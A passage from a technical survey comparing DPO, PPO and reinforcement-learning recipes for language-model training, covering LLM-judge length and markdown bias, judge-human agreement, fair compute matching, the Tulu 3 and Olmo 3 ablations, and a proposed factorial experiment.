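Here $q$ is the difference in quality between the two models, $d_x$ adjusts for the instruction, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Ignoring $d_x$, that model wins 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

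The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But it doesn't fully remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the corrected win rate of one DPO-trained model ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length the prompt asked for. That six-point difference is about four times the best alternative loss's lead over DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiment.

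Two studies of newer judges seem to disagree about length bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs of answers written to have the same content, with one about 2.8 times as long as the other. Other pairs compared an answer in plain prose with the same answer in markdown, with formatting such as headings and lists. The bias scores below are the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it chose the other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) instead measured how closely verdicts followed differences in length on ordinary answers from MT-Bench.

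| Judge | Bias towards padding | Bias towards markdown | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

The padded pairs test length bias better because ordinary answers differ in many other ways that can hide it. Markdown had an even larger effect on most of the judges. Two human readers chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A judge that favors formatting would overrate a policy like the one in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, which overused lists after RLHF.

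Norman and colleagues also compared 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, with human labels on MT-Bench. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs that people had not called ties. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the explanation, can't account for the whole difference. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The κ figures probably also include the ties, on which judges and people would agree less often.

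How closely a judge model's scores match human ratings also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. A 32B judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, but their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it. A panel like that would find no difference between RLHF and DPO even if there were a large one. Expertise may not be the cause of the gap, because the two panels also followed different procedures. The experts could see one another's first scores before a second round.

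A judge can also favour a model because the two are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that language-model judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself, from its ancestor or descendant, or from another model in its family. Training on preference labels from a related model could have a similar effect. GPT-4.1 judged part of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, and AlpacaEval's judge is a GPT-4 model, so the DPO model's high score there may partly reflect similar judgments by the two GPT models. In RLHF, the danger is greatest when researchers evaluate the policy with the reward model that trained it, as Gou and Nguyen did. Xu and colleagues avoided this on HH-RLHF.

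### What a fair comparison holds equal

*Tulu 3* reports a fairly careful comparison of PPO and DPO, in which PPO's reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO and both methods used the same prompts. PPO's average scores were similar to DPO's but slightly lower. Unlike DPO, PPO also trained on 300,000 answers that it generated itself, each scored by the reward model. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

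Removing one of these inequalities creates another. With the compute of one PPO run, DPO could do 14 runs, which would give it more tuning, or train on many more pairs, which would give it more labels. To give DPO as many new answers as PPO, researchers would have to switch to online DPO and add a source of labels. They could instead restrict PPO to stored answers, but this would remove what may be its main advantage.

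Methods that generate the same number of new answers can still receive different amounts of feedback. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares three methods that repeatedly sample and label new answers. On the same prompts, two of them generated 8 answers per prompt, but one called the judge 20 times and the other 16. The third generated 16 answers and also called the judge 16 times.

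Compute is also an unreliable measure because it depends on the software. The first reinforcement learning run for the 7B Olmo 3 Think model took about 15 days. After the team improved its code, a repeat of the run reached similar performance in 6 days. DPO would gain little from most of these improvements because it generates nothing during training. A software update could therefore change which method wins at equal running time.

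An earlier *Tulu 3* experiment shows how unequal tuning can affect the choice of a method. The team trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback, trying one setting for DPO, two for PPO and six for length-normalised DPO, which averages log-probabilities over an answer's length. DPO scored 55.2, the better PPO run 55.5 and the best length-normalised run 57.3. But the six length-normalised runs averaged 54.1, which is lower than DPO's score. If the team had tried only one of those six settings, chosen at random, they would have had a fair chance of rejecting the method they went on to use.

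Researchers can control more variables by asking a narrower question. Gorbatovski and colleagues excluded fresh sampling so that they could give every loss the same pairs and a similar hyperparameter search. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (August 2026) describes DPO and GRPO runs on both human and GPT labels. Each method used the same settings for both kinds of label, so the labels can be compared within each method. Comparing DPO with GRPO is harder because DPO used a batch size of 16 and GRPO one of 512, and their learning rates also differed.

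For a developer who has paid for 10,000 human judgments and has plenty of computers, comparing the methods on an equal number of labels makes more sense than comparing them on equal compute. RLHF should then be allowed to generate as many answers as it can use.

### Recipes that use both

Many developers use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (October 2026), a study of training-data detection, describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern training recipe. The reinforcement learning stage often uses verifiable rewards, so it adds to DPO's preference training rather than replacing it.

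Tülu 3 is an early example of training with DPO and then PPO. For the 8B version, DPO used about 271,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and PPO used about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The PPO stage raised the average score from 64.4 to 64.8 at 8B and from 75.9 to 76.0 at 70B. The gains were mostly in mathematics, where the 8B model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6. The 70B model's GSM8K score was already 93.5 and did not change.

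The team used DPO for the preference stage largely because PPO cost more and reward models were hard to evaluate. They acknowledged that more tuning might have improved PPO. Their choice is therefore stronger evidence that DPO was good value for them than that it produces better models.

The *Olmo 3* team tested each stage with and without the other. The table shows their 7B reasoning model's average on ten tests and its scores on four of them. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

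| Training | Average | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 57.6 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 62.7 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 62.4 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 64.2 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, close to the sum of 4.4, so the model seems to learn mostly different things from each stage, which is a good reason to use both. But each score comes from a single run, so the 0.8-point difference between DPO and reinforcement learning could be noise.

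The two stages also used different training data. In every DPO pair, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Reinforcement learning used the policy's own answers to other prompts, scored by tests and a language-model judge. DPO's lead in programming may therefore come from the contrast between a strong and a weak model's answers rather than from the DPO loss. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered an earlier checkpoint's average from 70.3 to 64.5, so imitation alone doesn't explain the lead.

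The *Olmo 3* ablation leaves out two useful comparisons. One would replace DPO with RLHF on the same pairs and then run the same final stage. The other would skip DPO and give its time and tuning to reinforcement learning. Without these comparisons, the results support DPO as a step before reinforcement learning but don't show that it is the best one.

A stage's effect also depends on the training before it. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity from Olmo 3 Instruct but only 4% from Olmo 3 Think, which had already lost 62% during SFT. RL then removed another 5% from Instruct and restored 4% to Think.

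Newer recipes make it even harder to isolate the effect of one method. The technical report *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a small model that first learns from a larger model's outputs and then has a short DPO stage. Several reinforcement learning runs and short SFT stages follow, and the developers average the parameters of checkpoints from different stages. Readers can't tell from a good final score how much DPO contributed.

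A recipe also reflects what its developers were looking for. The *Olmo 3* team chose the final Instruct model by average score, answer length and an informal "vibe test". Another team could run the same stages, choose a different checkpoint and draw different conclusions about the methods.

### The missing experiments

A direct test would vary five things independently:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
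| Loss | DPO, PPO, GRPO |
| Source of answers | Stored before training, sampled during training |
| Source of labels or scores | Weak reward model, strong reward model, true reward |
| Preference data | Narrow, varied |
| Task | Summaries, dialogue, programming |

A very large model could serve as the true reward on summaries and dialogue, as a separate reward model did in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The narrow and varied datasets would have the same number of pairs. PPO and GRPO can also train on stored answers if each prompt has enough of them. If DPO then matched PPO whenever both used fresh answers, and both got worse with stored ones, the source of the answers would explain the gap. If the winner changed with the reward model, the reward would be the better explanation.

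This design has 108 combinations, each with 15 tuning trials and 5 final runs, for a total of 2,160 runs. They would take about 65,000 machine-hours, or two weeks on 200 machines, assuming the running times in *Tulu 3* and that half the runs sample fresh answers. That is a lot of computing but not an absurd amount, and a version with 2B models would need much less. Spangher and colleagues have already done more than 3,500 runs at that size.

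Five final runs are enough to detect only large differences. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly as in Li's experiments, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.5 points between two combinations. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 16 runs each. Many published differences are smaller than that and come from a single run.

Some papers from the second half of 2026 use parts of this design. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* gives online and offline DPO equal numbers of labels and uses five seeds, but its task is protein structure. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (November 2026) compares methods in a commercial search system, where GRPO scored 0.0021 higher than DPO combined with an SFT-style loss. The paper lists checks its comparison still needs, including a matched baseline without DPO, repeated runs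 with different seeds, and confirmation that the evaluation judge was independent of the training judge.

Most of the controlled comparisons use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models need their own tests. Researchers could pick the few of the 108 combinations on which the small models differed most, write down a prediction for each, and run only those on a current model with at least 100 billion parameters.

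Human judges should compare the resulting models directly, without knowing which method produced which answer. When Rafailov and colleagues ran such a comparison, they used summaries from a model with 6 billion parameters. If people truly prefer one model 52% of the time, a study needs about 4,900 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Narayanan's results are a reason to report the judgments of experts and ordinary users separately.

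Comparisons of long conversations are also missing. A clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer but lead to a better result three turns later. *Olmo 3*'s multi-turn preference pairs differ only in the last turn, so a model can't learn about this delayed benefit from them. RLHF could score whole conversations, but someone would have to play the user during training. A simulated user would cost little, but the policy might learn to exploit its quirks.

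Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, make the same problem worse. A preference label on two attempts of 30 steps each doesn't identify the step that made the difference, and neither does a single reward at the end. When DPO uses stored attempts, the model also gets no feedback on the situations that its own new choices lead to. *Olmo 3* reports tool-use scores, but neither its DPO prompts nor its reinforcement learning prompts include a tool-use set. On LitQA2, a test of finding answers in scientific papers, the final stage raised the 32B model's score from 53.3 to 55.6 and lowered the 7B model's from 43.3 to 38.2. The test has only 75 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 points. A useful trial would train models with RLHF, offline DPO and online DPO on the same tool-use tasks and test them on several hundred new ones.
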